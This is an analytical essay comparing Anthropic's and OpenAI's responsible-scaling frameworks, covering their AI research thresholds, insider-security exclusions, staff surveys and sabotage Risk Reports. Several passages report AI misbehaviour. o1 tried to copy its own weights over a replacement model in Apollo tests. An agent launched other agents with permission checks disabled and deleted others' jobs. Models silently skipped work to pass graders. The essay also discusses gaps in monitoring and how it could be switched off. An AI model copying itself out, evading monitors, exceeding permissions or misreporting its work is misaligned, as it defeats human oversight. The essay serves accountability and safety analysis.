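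Hubinger was right that the thresholds existed, but Anthropic had also promised tests, and its changelog records the decision to drop that promise. His reply also shows how confusing the labels are. AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security, and AI R&D-5 requires ASL-4. Hubinger heads a safety team at Anthropic and still mismatched the numbers, so outsiders surely will too.

The charge of secrecy is about half right. Anthropic stated the change plainly in the changelog at the back of the policy. But on its public web page summarising each version, Anthropic mentioned only the new commitment to re-evaluate thresholds, not the one it replaced. Obsolete later amended its article to note that this page linked to a marked-up copy of the policy with a discussion of the change. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic dropped the promise about seven weeks before it released the first model it treated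 as needing ASL-3.

### Insiders with access to the weights

Until May 2025, Anthropic was committed to mitigating "most insider risk" under ASL-3 security, excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 narrowed the commitment to "basic" insider risk and excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them.

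"Basic" and "sophisticated" describe an insider's access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access to systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has standing access or can request it for a limited time. A new engineer who can request an hour's access is therefore "sophisticated". Anthropic still lists "internal employees" among the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop, but it now means only basic insiders, who would find theft hardest.

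It is unclear how many people this excludes. Anthropic wrote that a "relatively small number" of employees might be capable of stealing a model, but did not give a figure or explain which systems "process model weights". Critics pointed out that "process model weights" could cover every machine on which staff train or modify models, in which case the exclusion would apply to a large share of the technical staff.

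The exclusion may also weaken protection against outsiders. ASL-3 security still has to stop organised criminals and corporate spies, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic doesn't say how it would classify a gang that uses the stolen login of an engineer whom the security need not stop.

In October 2024 Anthropic published plans, which it described as non-binding, to replace standing high-level access to the weights with temporary access. Each grant would carry the fewest permissions possible and require a stated justification and an employee's approval. These controls may well exist, but since version 2.2 Anthropic can meet the ASL-3 standard even if they would not stop a determined engineer with access.

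Anthropic gave different reasons for weapons and for AI research. For weapons, it worried that many people would get hold of an unguarded model. It thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. For AI R&D-4, it wrote that the threats "generally do not depend on model weight theft" and instead involve AI systems sabotaging the company from the inside.

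That is a strange claim about a threshold that carries only two duties, one of which is security. The security standard exists to prevent theft, and Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the announcement that accompanied Claude Opus 4, gives that as the purpose of its security controls. Either theft hardly matters at AI R&D-4, and the security duty is aimed mainly at the wrong danger, or it matters enough to justify the duty, and Anthropic needs a better reason for leaving out the people best placed to commit it.

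Anthropic could reply that "generally" allows for some risk of theft. On this view, it makes sense to keep out criminals and competitors, who are numerous, while accepting a small risk of theft by a trusted employee. Stopping engineers from misusing access they need for their work is also expensive and slows research.

But Anthropic's own texts suggest that theft is a serious risk here. In 2023 it described the danger of AI research only as what a malicious developer could do with stolen weights, and it has never explained why such a developer would gain less now. Six weeks before version 2.2, it had required protection against states at AI R&D-5. ASL-3 security therefore has to be good enough for every model between the two thresholds, including one that doubles the pace of research but falls well short of a thousandfold scale-up in a year. A rival that bought a copy of that model from an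 engineer could also speed up its own research, without any of Anthropic's safeguards.

The sabotage argument gives Anthropic a reason to keep well-placed insiders within the standard's scope. An AI system that does research inside the company will often need access to the machines that run models, so it is in much the same position as a "sophisticated" employee. Requiring a second person's approval and keeping detailed logs would make it harder for an engineer to copy the weights, and for a model to copy itself out or tamper with a training run. Anthropic made this connection in 2023, when it sketched ASL-4 security that would hold even if employees and the model itself helped a thief steal the weights.

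Anthropic published the exclusion eight days before it activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, and didn't explain the timing. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing before any of its models needed the standard. It may have learned late in that work how hard it is to guard against its own engineers. Outsiders can't tell whether it could have met the earlier wording.

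Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4 was below AI R&D-4, so for AI research the exclusion mattered mainly for later models. Anthropic now had ASL-3 security in place for its most capable model. If a successor under the same protections crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic's only new duty would be to write the affirmative case.

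## Anthropic, late 2025 to 2026: the AI research duties are applied, then replaced

No Claude model triggered the AI R&D-4 duty. Anthropic had already activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because of weapons risks, so the affirmative case was the only new duty at this level. By February 2026 the company had concluded that Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were all below the threshold, but its evidence for this became weaker as the models improved. Later that month it replaced both the threshold and the duties attached to it.

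### Ruling out a junior researcher

For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used two internal suites of AI research tasks and a survey of its own staff. It kept the same arrangement for Claude Opus 4.5. The tasks that Anthropic set Opus 4.5 resemble pieces of a researcher's work:

- speeding up kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips
- making forecasts from data
- training a language model, and separately improving one by rewarding good answers
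- teaching a four-legged robot to move by the same kind of reward
- writing a novel compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions

As with the 2024 checkpoint, failing these tasks was enough to show that a model had not reached the threshold. A model that passed might still be unable to choose what to try next, notice a wrong result or keep a project going for weeks, so the tests were informative only while models failed them.

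By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had "saturated most of our automated evaluations", as Anthropic admitted in a passage quoted by LifeArchitect (2026) in *The Memo*. Those evaluations could therefore no longer help show that a model was below the threshold. On the hard version of the kernel task, Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster, according to the summary page *Claude Opus 4.6*, and the later Claude Mythos Preview made it 399 times faster. The models were clearly still improving at kernels, but these speedups don't help much in deciding whether a model could hold a job.

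### The survey of sixteen

That left the staff survey, in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", its grade for entry-level researchers, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around the model. Eleven chose the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had grown more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

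That was not quite accurate. METR (2026) found that one of the five never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted this as a negative answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the error.

The answer options are a bigger problem, because someone who put the chance at 2% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%. METR's longer *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that the answers were compatible with any probability from zero to 50%, and suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance". It also objected that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct answers that overstated the risk but not those that understated it. METR had seen only summaries of those conversations, and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

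The form itself may have nudged people too. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the top that their answers were a main input to the decision. It put the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". (The title is also another case of muddled labels, since AI R&D-4 called for ASL-3 security.)

Anthropic had set a lenient standard for surveys of this kind. It treated the threshold as ruled out if a majority of respondents thought the model couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and a majority estimated the productivity gain at less than threefold. With 16 respondents, seven could have thought the model could automate the job without changing the result. Even one or two such answers from people who use the model every day would be a reason to investigate further.

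Staff estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%, so at least half thought their productivity had at least doubled. METR distrusts these estimates because its own research has found that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. The same objection applies to the answers Anthropic used to clear the model.

METR still accepted the conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk by automating research. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the published evidence alone. Anthropic did not have those months of public use when it released the model, so its conclusion was probably right but rested on evidence that METR thought inadequate.

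The blogger Zvi came to a similar view in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He thought releasing the model under ASL-3 was correct and considered every other company's system worse, but said Anthropic was now relying on "vibes". He doubted that the same process would reliably give the right answer for Claude Opus 5.

### Sabotage reports without a trigger

Anthropic largely agreed about the difficulty. In a statement on 10 February 2026, it said that Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". For this reason, it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. It published the Opus 4.6 report with the statement.

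Sabotage here means a model using its position inside a company to do lasting damage, for example by weakening safety research or corrupting the training of later models. A report on this risk covers much of what the affirmative case required.

Anthropic had already tried the exercise once, in a pilot report that Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released on 28 October 2025. The report covered the models the company had deployed as of that summer, and they described it as practice for possible future obligations. They found a very low but not fully negligible risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

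The pilot's argument was based on Opus 4, the model that Anthropic (2025) had studied most closely, and included conditions under which the same reasoning would cover a later model. Opus 4.1 met those conditions. The team left out most of what it had learned from Opus 4 after release, because a new model would have no such record. This makes a safety case harder to write, since it excludes the kind of evidence that persuaded METR in its review of Opus 4.6.

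METR (2025) reviewed the pilot and agreed with its conclusion, with reservations. It thought the report might be overconfident about how Opus 4 was inclined to behave and how reliably monitoring would catch misbehavior. METR argued that Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not expose. It considered this unlikely because the model's abilities were limited, a reason that will weaken as models improve.

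### Early compliance, or a way round the trigger?

Anthropic arguably honoured the duty early. It practised on models it judged to be below the threshold, sought an outside review, and then published a report on Opus 4.6 although no finding required it to. It described that report as "consistent with" its commitment to develop an affirmative case. Because ASL-3 security was already in place, a formal finding that Opus 4.6 had crossed AI R&D-4 would have required little more than this report.

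The case against starts with Anthropic's own policy, which since October 2024 had treated a model as over a threshold unless the company could show that it was far enough below. A survey whose lowest option is "less than 50%" doesn't show that. In May 2025, Anthropic had also applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. It could have taken the same precaution with Opus 4.6 by treating it as past AI R&D-4.

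A required safeguard had to be in place before deployment, whereas Anthropic said at launch that the Opus 4.6 report would follow shortly afterwards. It called the published text the "external-facing version", so staff may have finished an internal one sooner. If the model had crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic would also have had to confirm that it was far enough from AI R&D-5, the level that required security against states. Anthropic could also choose which models its voluntary promise covered, because it alone decided what "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5 meant.

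On balance, Anthropic did the work the duty called for but avoided the finding that would have made that work compulsory. This probably made little difference to the risk from Opus 4.6. It matters more as a precedent, because when the company could no longer test for the threshold, it substituted an action of its own choosing. It withdrew the threshold two weeks after the statement.

### Where each duty went in version 3.0

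Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and completely rewrote the earlier policy. Anthropic divided its safeguards into plans that it would pursue whatever other companies did and recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It also stopped assigning an ASL to future models because it had found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". The rewrite split up the 2025 duties on AI research.

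| Duty or threshold in 2025 | From February 2026 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative case at AI R&D-4 | Sabotage analysis in regular Risk Reports | Tightened on timing, loosened on the standard to meet |
| ASL-3 security at AI R&D-4 | Plan to maintain or improve ASL-3 protections, listed under weapons | Kept, but no longer tied to AI research |
| Security against states at AI R&D-5 | Industry-wide recommendation, beside company goals for security research | Loosened from a requirement to advice |
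| Entry-level researcher threshold | No equivalent | Dropped |

Of the 2025 AI research duties, the affirmative case has the strongest replacement. Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that posed significant extra risk. Those internal models include, at a minimum, any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The 2025 duty would have begun only when a model could replace a junior researcher, whereas the new one applies regularly and directly covers the internal use that makes AI research automation dangerous.

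However, Anthropic now has to show less. The 2025 policy required it to explain in its affirmative case how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In a Risk Report, Anthropic sets out the remaining risk and explains whether it believes the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the analysis is good enough. A company following this policy could candidly report a serious risk, argue that the benefits were larger, and carry on.

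The policy recommends that any developer in this position make "a strong argument" that its models will not carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting that standard but can't guarantee it, whereas AI R&D-4 had contained a promise.

Protection against states became even less of an obligation. For models that automate research, Anthropic now recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's level 4, so that even a top-tier state would not become much more dangerous by stealing the weights. It is doubtful that level 4 would achieve this, because RAND reserves level 5 for the best-resourced state operations. The recommendation also covers malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had excluded every employee with access to the weights from the threats covered by its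 own ASL-3 standard.

Anthropic's own plan at this threshold is to fund "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers, assess its models' alignment systematically, and develop its internal testing until it finds more ways round its safeguards than outside bug hunters do. The company also aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. This would bring back, on a larger scale, the internal logging rule that Anthropic dropped in 2024.

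Most of these projects belong to a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic will grade itself publicly and try not to lower goals merely because it has missed them. Missing a goal would therefore be embarrassing, but the roadmap does not require Anthropic to stop training a model until the goal is met.

Crossing the threshold still has a few consequences. If a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed it, and Anthropic has removed information a safety researcher would need, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish comments. Two commitments about competitors also apply only to models past the threshold. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it, so the company controls when an outsider must check its judgement.

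### Three wordings of one threshold

Version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4 and kept only the higher of the two 2025 levels, AI R&D-5, with its standard reworded. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed when a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". It also said that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible, although AI R&D-4 had been an earlier threshold of that sort.

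Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from 2 April, replaced this wording after five weeks. It set out two ways to cross the AI research threshold, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from 8 July, made one of them harder to meet.

| Version | Replacing staff | Speeding up progress | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February) | No separate test | A model could fit two years of progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
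| 3.1 (April) | All research scientists and engineers, within a factor of five on cost | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | The rate expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 (July) | Same as 3.1 | Same as 3.1, and further acceleration seems likely | That rate, and also the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much |

The first route is far more demanding than AI R&D-4, which in 2025 required a model to do the work of only the most junior employees. Since April 2026, models have had to replace the entire research staff, including the people who decide what to work on. If models did everything except the work of the most senior tenth, Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold by this route.

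METR raised a version of this problem in its review of the February report. It said progress might still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction. The second route is meant to cover that case, but it applies only once the pace of progress has doubled or Anthropic expects it to.

In April, Anthropic explained that the February wording meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, though readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. The median employee in the Opus 4.6 survey had already reported a 100% gain in productivity, so on that looser reading Anthropic might have been at the threshold on the day it adopted the wording.

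Anthropic illustrates the difference with an ordinary year in which compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Fitting two such years into one would produce an 81-fold gain (9²). As under AI R&D-5, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress alone would not be enough, because algorithms would improve ninefold but compute would still grow only threefold, for a 27-fold gain. Making researchers twice as productive might achieve even less.

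### Why steady progress would not count

The April wording did not settle whether the threshold would be crossed if AI tools did much to sustain AI progress while its pace stayed constant or slowed. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that it would not.

In the same example, if chips became scarce and the easy improvements ran out, the yearly gain without AI might fall from ninefold to threefold. If AI tools brought it back up to ninefold, they would have doubled the pace of progress, because 3² is 9, and the threshold could be met on the April comparison. It would not be met on the July comparison, because progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate of earlier years, over at least three generations of models. If that rate was ninefold a year, the company would need to see or expect an 81-fold yearly gain.

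Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI speeds up the building of still better AI. If other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, progress will most likely continue much as before. The company also replaced "could lead to even greater acceleration" with "seems likely to lead", so the possibility of further acceleration is no longer enough to meet the threshold.

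This is a coherent definition of runaway progress, and it is practical because it relies on the record of past progress rather than on how fast AI would have advanced without AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic also fixed the historical comparison to a time before AI contributed much, so the threshold can't rise each time AI-assisted research reaches a record pace.

But most of the safeguards listed at this threshold respond to what the models can do, which is the same whether or not overall progress accelerates. In the example, AI accounts for half of the year's progress on the logarithmic scale that Anthropic uses. Models doing that much of the work would have many chances to tamper with their successors. A state that stole one could double the pace of its own research, and might not face the same shortage of chips. The slowdown might also end suddenly if a new supply of chips arrived.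 Progress could then jump to 81-fold within a year, and this threshold would have given Anthropic no warning during the shortage. The separate duty to report on sabotage covers part of this gap, but not the theft.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, covering its models up to 15 July. It rated the risk from automated research as low and said that its models had not crossed the threshold. According to Webull, the company reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code it merged into production, and that AI had significantly sped up its AI research but had not yet doubled its speed. The April wording used a similar comparison, so the July revision probably did not change the result.

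Anthropic was less sure of this conclusion than it had been in February. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The finding covered a model that Anthropic called Model 2 and had no plans to release externally.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) describes a newer test, CoBench, on which models still had room to improve. It measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers had met and solved. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could diagnose reliably, and estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and Model 2 62.8%. Model 2 gained 12.5 points over Mythos 5, and two more gains of that size would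 take a model past 85%. However, the scores are noisy enough for Mythos 5 to fall below its predecessor, and diagnosing a known problem is easier than finding a good question.

Whether models can replace junior researchers no longer affects the decision. Zvi reports that substantial numbers of engineers now say models could perhaps fully replace junior employees within several months. Answers like these would have been central evidence on AI R&D-4 under the 2025 policy, but they trigger nothing under version 3.4 because senior staff remain hard to replace.

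For the second route, Anthropic tracks an index of overall AI capability. Its Opus models were on the trend line, and its Mythos models were several months ahead of it. Such a jump counts only if automation plausibly caused much of it, and Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused this one. That conclusion may well be right, but it means the test relies heavily on the company's explanation of its own success.

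Anthropic also described the doubling as a potential early warning of something worse, a year in which effective compute rises by a factor of between 10³ and 10¹⁰. How early the warning would come depends on the baseline. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, doubling the pace produces an 81-fold gain, which is still below that range. At the 35-fold yearly growth in its 2025 policy, doubling the pace produces a gain of about 1,000-fold, which is already at the bottom of the range.

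System cards for other recent models mostly compare them with the strongest one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 found in May that the model did not advance the company's frontier. In July, Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research, and "not close" to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. This is a reasonable way to save work, but any mistake about the strongest model carries over to the models compared with it.

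### What the sabotage analysis now contains

The August report also includes the successor to the affirmative case. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic mainly argues that current models are poor at pursuing a goal covertly. They struggle to reason without writing their thoughts down, so monitoring would probably expose a model that planned serious sabotage.

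The company disclosed weaknesses in that monitoring. AI monitors read much of what its models write and do for most internal users, and staff review about 50 flagged sessions a week. A second filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two categories it also discards most of the genuine alarms. Anthropic acknowledged that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps, and that there were simple ways to switch the monitoring off.

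In one incident, an employee whose AI use nobody monitored gave an agent an open-ended task. The agent started other agents, with permission checks disabled, on a cluster that held very sensitive resources. Staff noticed only when it deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic disclosed this voluntarily, which counts in favour of regular reports.

Zvi welcomed the candour but found several of the safety arguments weaker than he had expected. He expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and would rather they kept to it and accepted the consequences. Nobody outside Anthropic had to review the report, because no model had crossed the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review since April but did not do so.

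Progress on the safeguards has been uneven. In April, Anthropic marked its goal of launching security moonshots as achieved and replaced it with more detailed goals. By 19 October, according to its roadmap, it had met its goal for internal testing of its safeguards more than two months early and had begun signing all internal model traffic to detect tampering. In August, the weights were still under ASL-3 security, with attacks by states still out of scope, even though Model 2 was already in use inside the company.

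In mid-November 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy. Its next Risk Report is due by the middle of February 2027.

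## OpenAI, December 2023: AI research as one part of "model autonomy"

OpenAI attached duties to AI research ten months before Anthropic did. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) placed AI research in a broader category called model autonomy, which also covered self-replication. The duties began at a rating of High. OpenAI rated its models Low or Medium in this category in 2024 and early 2025, so the duties never took effect for AI research.

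### Two scores in each category

OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category. A High or Critical rating in any one category triggered the duties for that level. OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

OpenAI gave each model two scores per category. For the pre-mitigation score, it tested the model without safety measures, along with versions trained further for the misuse in question, to find the worst case. For the post-mitigation score, it ran the same tests with the safeguards in place. The pre-mitigation score determined how well OpenAI had to guard the model, and the post-mitigation score determined whether it could release the model or continue developing it.

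In a hypothetical scorecard, OpenAI described a model that could buy extra server space before mitigation but failed to do so afterwards, which lowered its autonomy score from Medium to Low. Scoring a model after mitigation works well when the risk comes from customers, who get only the mitigated version, but less well for AI research, because OpenAI's own researchers want the ability left intact. OpenAI could train the public version to refuse machine learning work, score that version as Medium, and give its staff the unmitigated version.

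### The autonomy levels

The autonomy category combined two kinds of ability. At Medium and Critical, a model needed to meet only one of the descriptions.

| Level | AI research and coding | Replication and resources |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Single actions, on instruction | Single actions, on instruction |
| Medium | Well-specified coding tasks on a toy or standalone project | Chains of varied actions that acquire resources, such as renting a server or completing a paid freelance job |
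| High | Open-ended, novel machine learning tasks on a production codebase that are a significant step towards self-improvement | None |
| Critical | Fully autonomous AI research | Surviving and replicating profitably in the wild with minimal instruction, or copying its own weights out past current security |

OpenAI's example for High was a pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase) that trains a new model on varied data to make it better at editing code. OpenAI thought a model at this level would speed up AI research immediately. It did not expect a runaway process yet, because the model might make only limited improvements and would still lack computing power.

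A model could not reach High through self-replication. One that kept getting better at earning money and copying itself would have gone from Medium straight to Critical, skipping the level at which OpenAI had to harden its security. AI research was therefore more central to OpenAI's category than the name "model autonomy" suggests. Anthropic's first framework had the opposite gap, with a self-replication trigger but no duties for AI research.

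At the Critical level, OpenAI feared an "intelligence explosion", which it defined as a cycle in which an AI system improves itself and so becomes able to make further improvements. It warned that a burst of gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react to them". Anthropic gave a very similar reason for its own threshold in October 2024.

OpenAI's example of fully autonomous research was a model that finds and validates a twofold improvement in compute efficiency by itself. Anthropic later used an estimate that algorithms improve about 2.8-fold a year, which would make a twofold gain roughly eight months of progress for the whole field (2.8^0.67 ≈ 2). That is a lot for one model, though people regularly achieve gains of this size. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that GPT-4.5 has more than ten times the computational efficiency of GPT-4, which is over three doublings in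 about two years. OpenAI set no time limit, so a model that took three years to find the gain would also have counted.

The blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was very happy that the framework existed, but thought the Critical thresholds and the High threshold for autonomy were set too high. His complaint about High is strong because, by OpenAI's own account, a model at that level already speeds up AI research, so an outsider would have gained a lot by stealing a model just below High, before the stronger security was required.

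### The duties at High and Critical

OpenAI set three "safety baselines" and added a condition about alignment at Critical:

- **Security:** by the time a model reached High before mitigation, OpenAI had to harden its security to stop anyone from getting round its safeguards by stealing the model.
- **Deployment:** OpenAI could deploy only models that scored Medium or below after mitigation.
- **Development:** OpenAI could develop a model further only if it scored High or below after mitigation.
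- **Alignment:** for a model that was Critical before mitigation, OpenAI needed "dependable evidence" that it would not start critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

OpenAI set no fixed standard for the security duty. It listed measures that it "might require", such as limiting access to a named set of people and running the model only in restricted environments, and left its own security team to judge what was enough. In a worked example about persuasion, it named foreign disinformation groups as the most likely to steal the model. It named no attackers for AI research, where the obvious ones are rival developers and states with AI programmes. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, by contrast, listed the attackers that its security measures had to stop.

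OpenAI defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact", so the limit on deployment didn't cover use by its own staff. If a model reached High because it could do open-ended machine learning work, OpenAI could have used thousands of copies to develop the next model, as long as it had hardened its security. Only the limit on development might have applied inside the company, and it began at Critical.

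If a model scored Critical after mitigations, OpenAI had to lower the score to High before improving the model's capabilities further, though it could continue work that made the model safer. It didn't explain what would lower the score of a model that can do AI research alone. Refusing to help with weapons makes a model safer and leaves it useful to other customers, but a model that refuses to do AI research can't serve as an AI researcher. OpenAI could perhaps have capped the model's computing power or required a person to approve each experiment. OpenAI itself would have decided whether a model under those limits was still "fully" autonomous.

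The alignment condition resembles the affirmative case that Anthropic sketched for ASL-4 three months earlier, but it covers only what a model starts without instructions. An intelligence explosion could easily begin with an instruction, because the company that builds an automated researcher will presumably ask it to do research.

Later tests of OpenAI's o1 model show how hard it would be to decide what counts as dependable evidence. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes tests by Apollo Research, which checks models for deception. Apollo told o1 to pursue a goal strongly, then let it find memos saying that its developers considered it misaligned and would replace it. In 2% of cases, o1 tried to copy what it believed were its own weights over the new model, but it never did so when Apollo gave it the goal without the strong instruction. Successful self-exfiltration, which nobody had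 asked for, would have been a critical-level act, but OpenAI had never said what failure rate it would accept. Apollo also recommended monitoring models' reasoning for scheming when companies use them for automated AI research, which the beta framework did not require.

### Forecasts and the testing interval

The baselines also applied if OpenAI forecast that a model would reach a risk level, since measures such as better security take time to build. In a second worked example, staff discover a much better prompting technique and project that a model still in training will be Critical for cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops training the model until it has mitigations to keep the score at High, and prepares security against every newly relevant attacker.

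For AI research, this was potentially the most valuable part of the framework, because waiting for a test result could mean acting after the speed-up had begun, but it depended on somebody making the forecast. The Preparedness team, which ran the tests, was to report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. The leadership made the final decision unless the board reversed it.

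OpenAI promised to test often enough to catch any significant change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic's testing interval was a fourfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it doubles in a little over three months. OpenAI didn't say how long a round of tests took.

### How OpenAI scored autonomy in practice

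OpenAI reported the scores in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. The Preparedness team ran "indicator" tests, and the Safety Advisory Group used the results to choose a level. OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low in August 2024, when it scored 0% on tasks related to self-replication. With OpenAI's *o1 System Card* that September, which covered the preview and mini versions of o1, it began to report tests of research engineering as well. By February 2025 the main tests were:

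- 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems based on OpenAI's interviews for research engineers
- SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes real problems reported in open-source software
- "agentic tasks", such as setting up an open language model on a server, which are steps towards self-replication
- MLE-bench, 75 machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle, in which a model usually has 24 hours to earn at least a bronze medal
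- OpenAI PRs, in which a model has to reproduce pull requests that OpenAI's employees had made, and hidden tests check the code

| Model | Date | Autonomy | Selected results |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Low | 41% on SWE-bench Verified |
| o1 | December 2024 | Low | 41% on SWE-bench Verified |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Medium | 61% on SWE-bench Verified with special tools, 0% on OpenAI PRs |
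| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium | 68% on SWE-bench Verified, 11% on MLE-bench |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Low | 11% on MLE-bench |

The interview questions soon stopped being informative. o1-preview got up to 80% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 60% for GPT-4o, and o3-mini solved 92% of the coding problems on the first try. OpenAI noted that these questions take about an hour, while real machine learning research takes from a month to more than a year.

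A person had to check the results of the agentic tasks. Several models occasionally passed the automatic grader on the hardest tasks, but staff who read the records found that the models had left out major parts of the work without saying so. In several runs, for example, a model had set up an easier language model than the one specified. OpenAI did not count these as passes.

It is hard to see why OpenAI rated o1 only Low for model autonomy. To reach Medium, a model needed to do well-specified coding tasks on a toy project, and o1 could fix about two-fifths of the reported problems in real projects. METR found that an earlier version, with tools adapted to it, performed about as well as people given two hours per task. METR thought this result understated the model's ability, since around 70% of the failures looked spurious. OpenAI said only that o1 did not advance self-exfiltration, self-improvement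 or resource acquisition enough for Medium.

Nearly two months later, OpenAI (2025) made o3-mini its first model to be rated Medium for autonomy, mainly because of its score on SWE-bench Verified. But o3-mini reached 61% only with an internal set of tools for editing and debugging files. With the standard set-up, the version OpenAI launched scored 39% and o1 scored 48%. The change from Low to Medium may therefore have been due more to the tools than to the model, and o1 might also have been rated Medium if OpenAI had tested it with the same tools.

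OpenAI's evidence that o3-mini was below High was even weaker. The most relevant test was OpenAI PRs, because the framework's example of High was a pull request. On that test, o3-mini scored 0%, and OpenAI suspected the model was confused about the format for using its tools. It kept trying to call a tool that didn't exist, despite repeated corrections. If that was why it scored zero, the result is little evidence of whether the model could do machine learning research.

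Deep research, a version of o3 built for browsing the web, did much better. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* reports that it scored 30 percentage points higher than o1 on OpenAI PRs. It also scored 35 points higher than GPT-4.5, so it must have reproduced at least 35% of the pull requests. Yet OpenAI explained the model's Medium rating in almost the same words it used for o3-mini, saying that it "still performs poorly" on tests of real-world machine learning research.

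That rating is defensible. The pull requests came with written descriptions of the required changes, so they were not open-ended, and most pull requests are not a significant step towards self-improvement. Deep research also won medals in only 11% of the Kaggle competitions. But OpenAI didn't state in the autonomy sections of these cards what score would have meant High, so outsiders couldn't tell how close the model was.

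The move to Medium triggered none of the baselines, but OpenAI did list the mitigations it had in place or under way. The only one specific to autonomy in OpenAI's *Deep research*, the web version of the card, was "threat model development" for self-exfiltration and self-improvement. OpenAI was still working out how these dangers might arise fourteen months after setting thresholds for them.

The rating then returned to Low for GPT-4.5, although it was OpenAI's largest language model. METR estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete tasks of about 30 minutes with 50% reliability. OpenAI said the model was not a frontier model and scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the tests. According to the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI launched its next models in April 2025 under a new version of the framework, which made AI self-improvement a separate category.

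## OpenAI, April 2025: AI self-improvement becomes its own category

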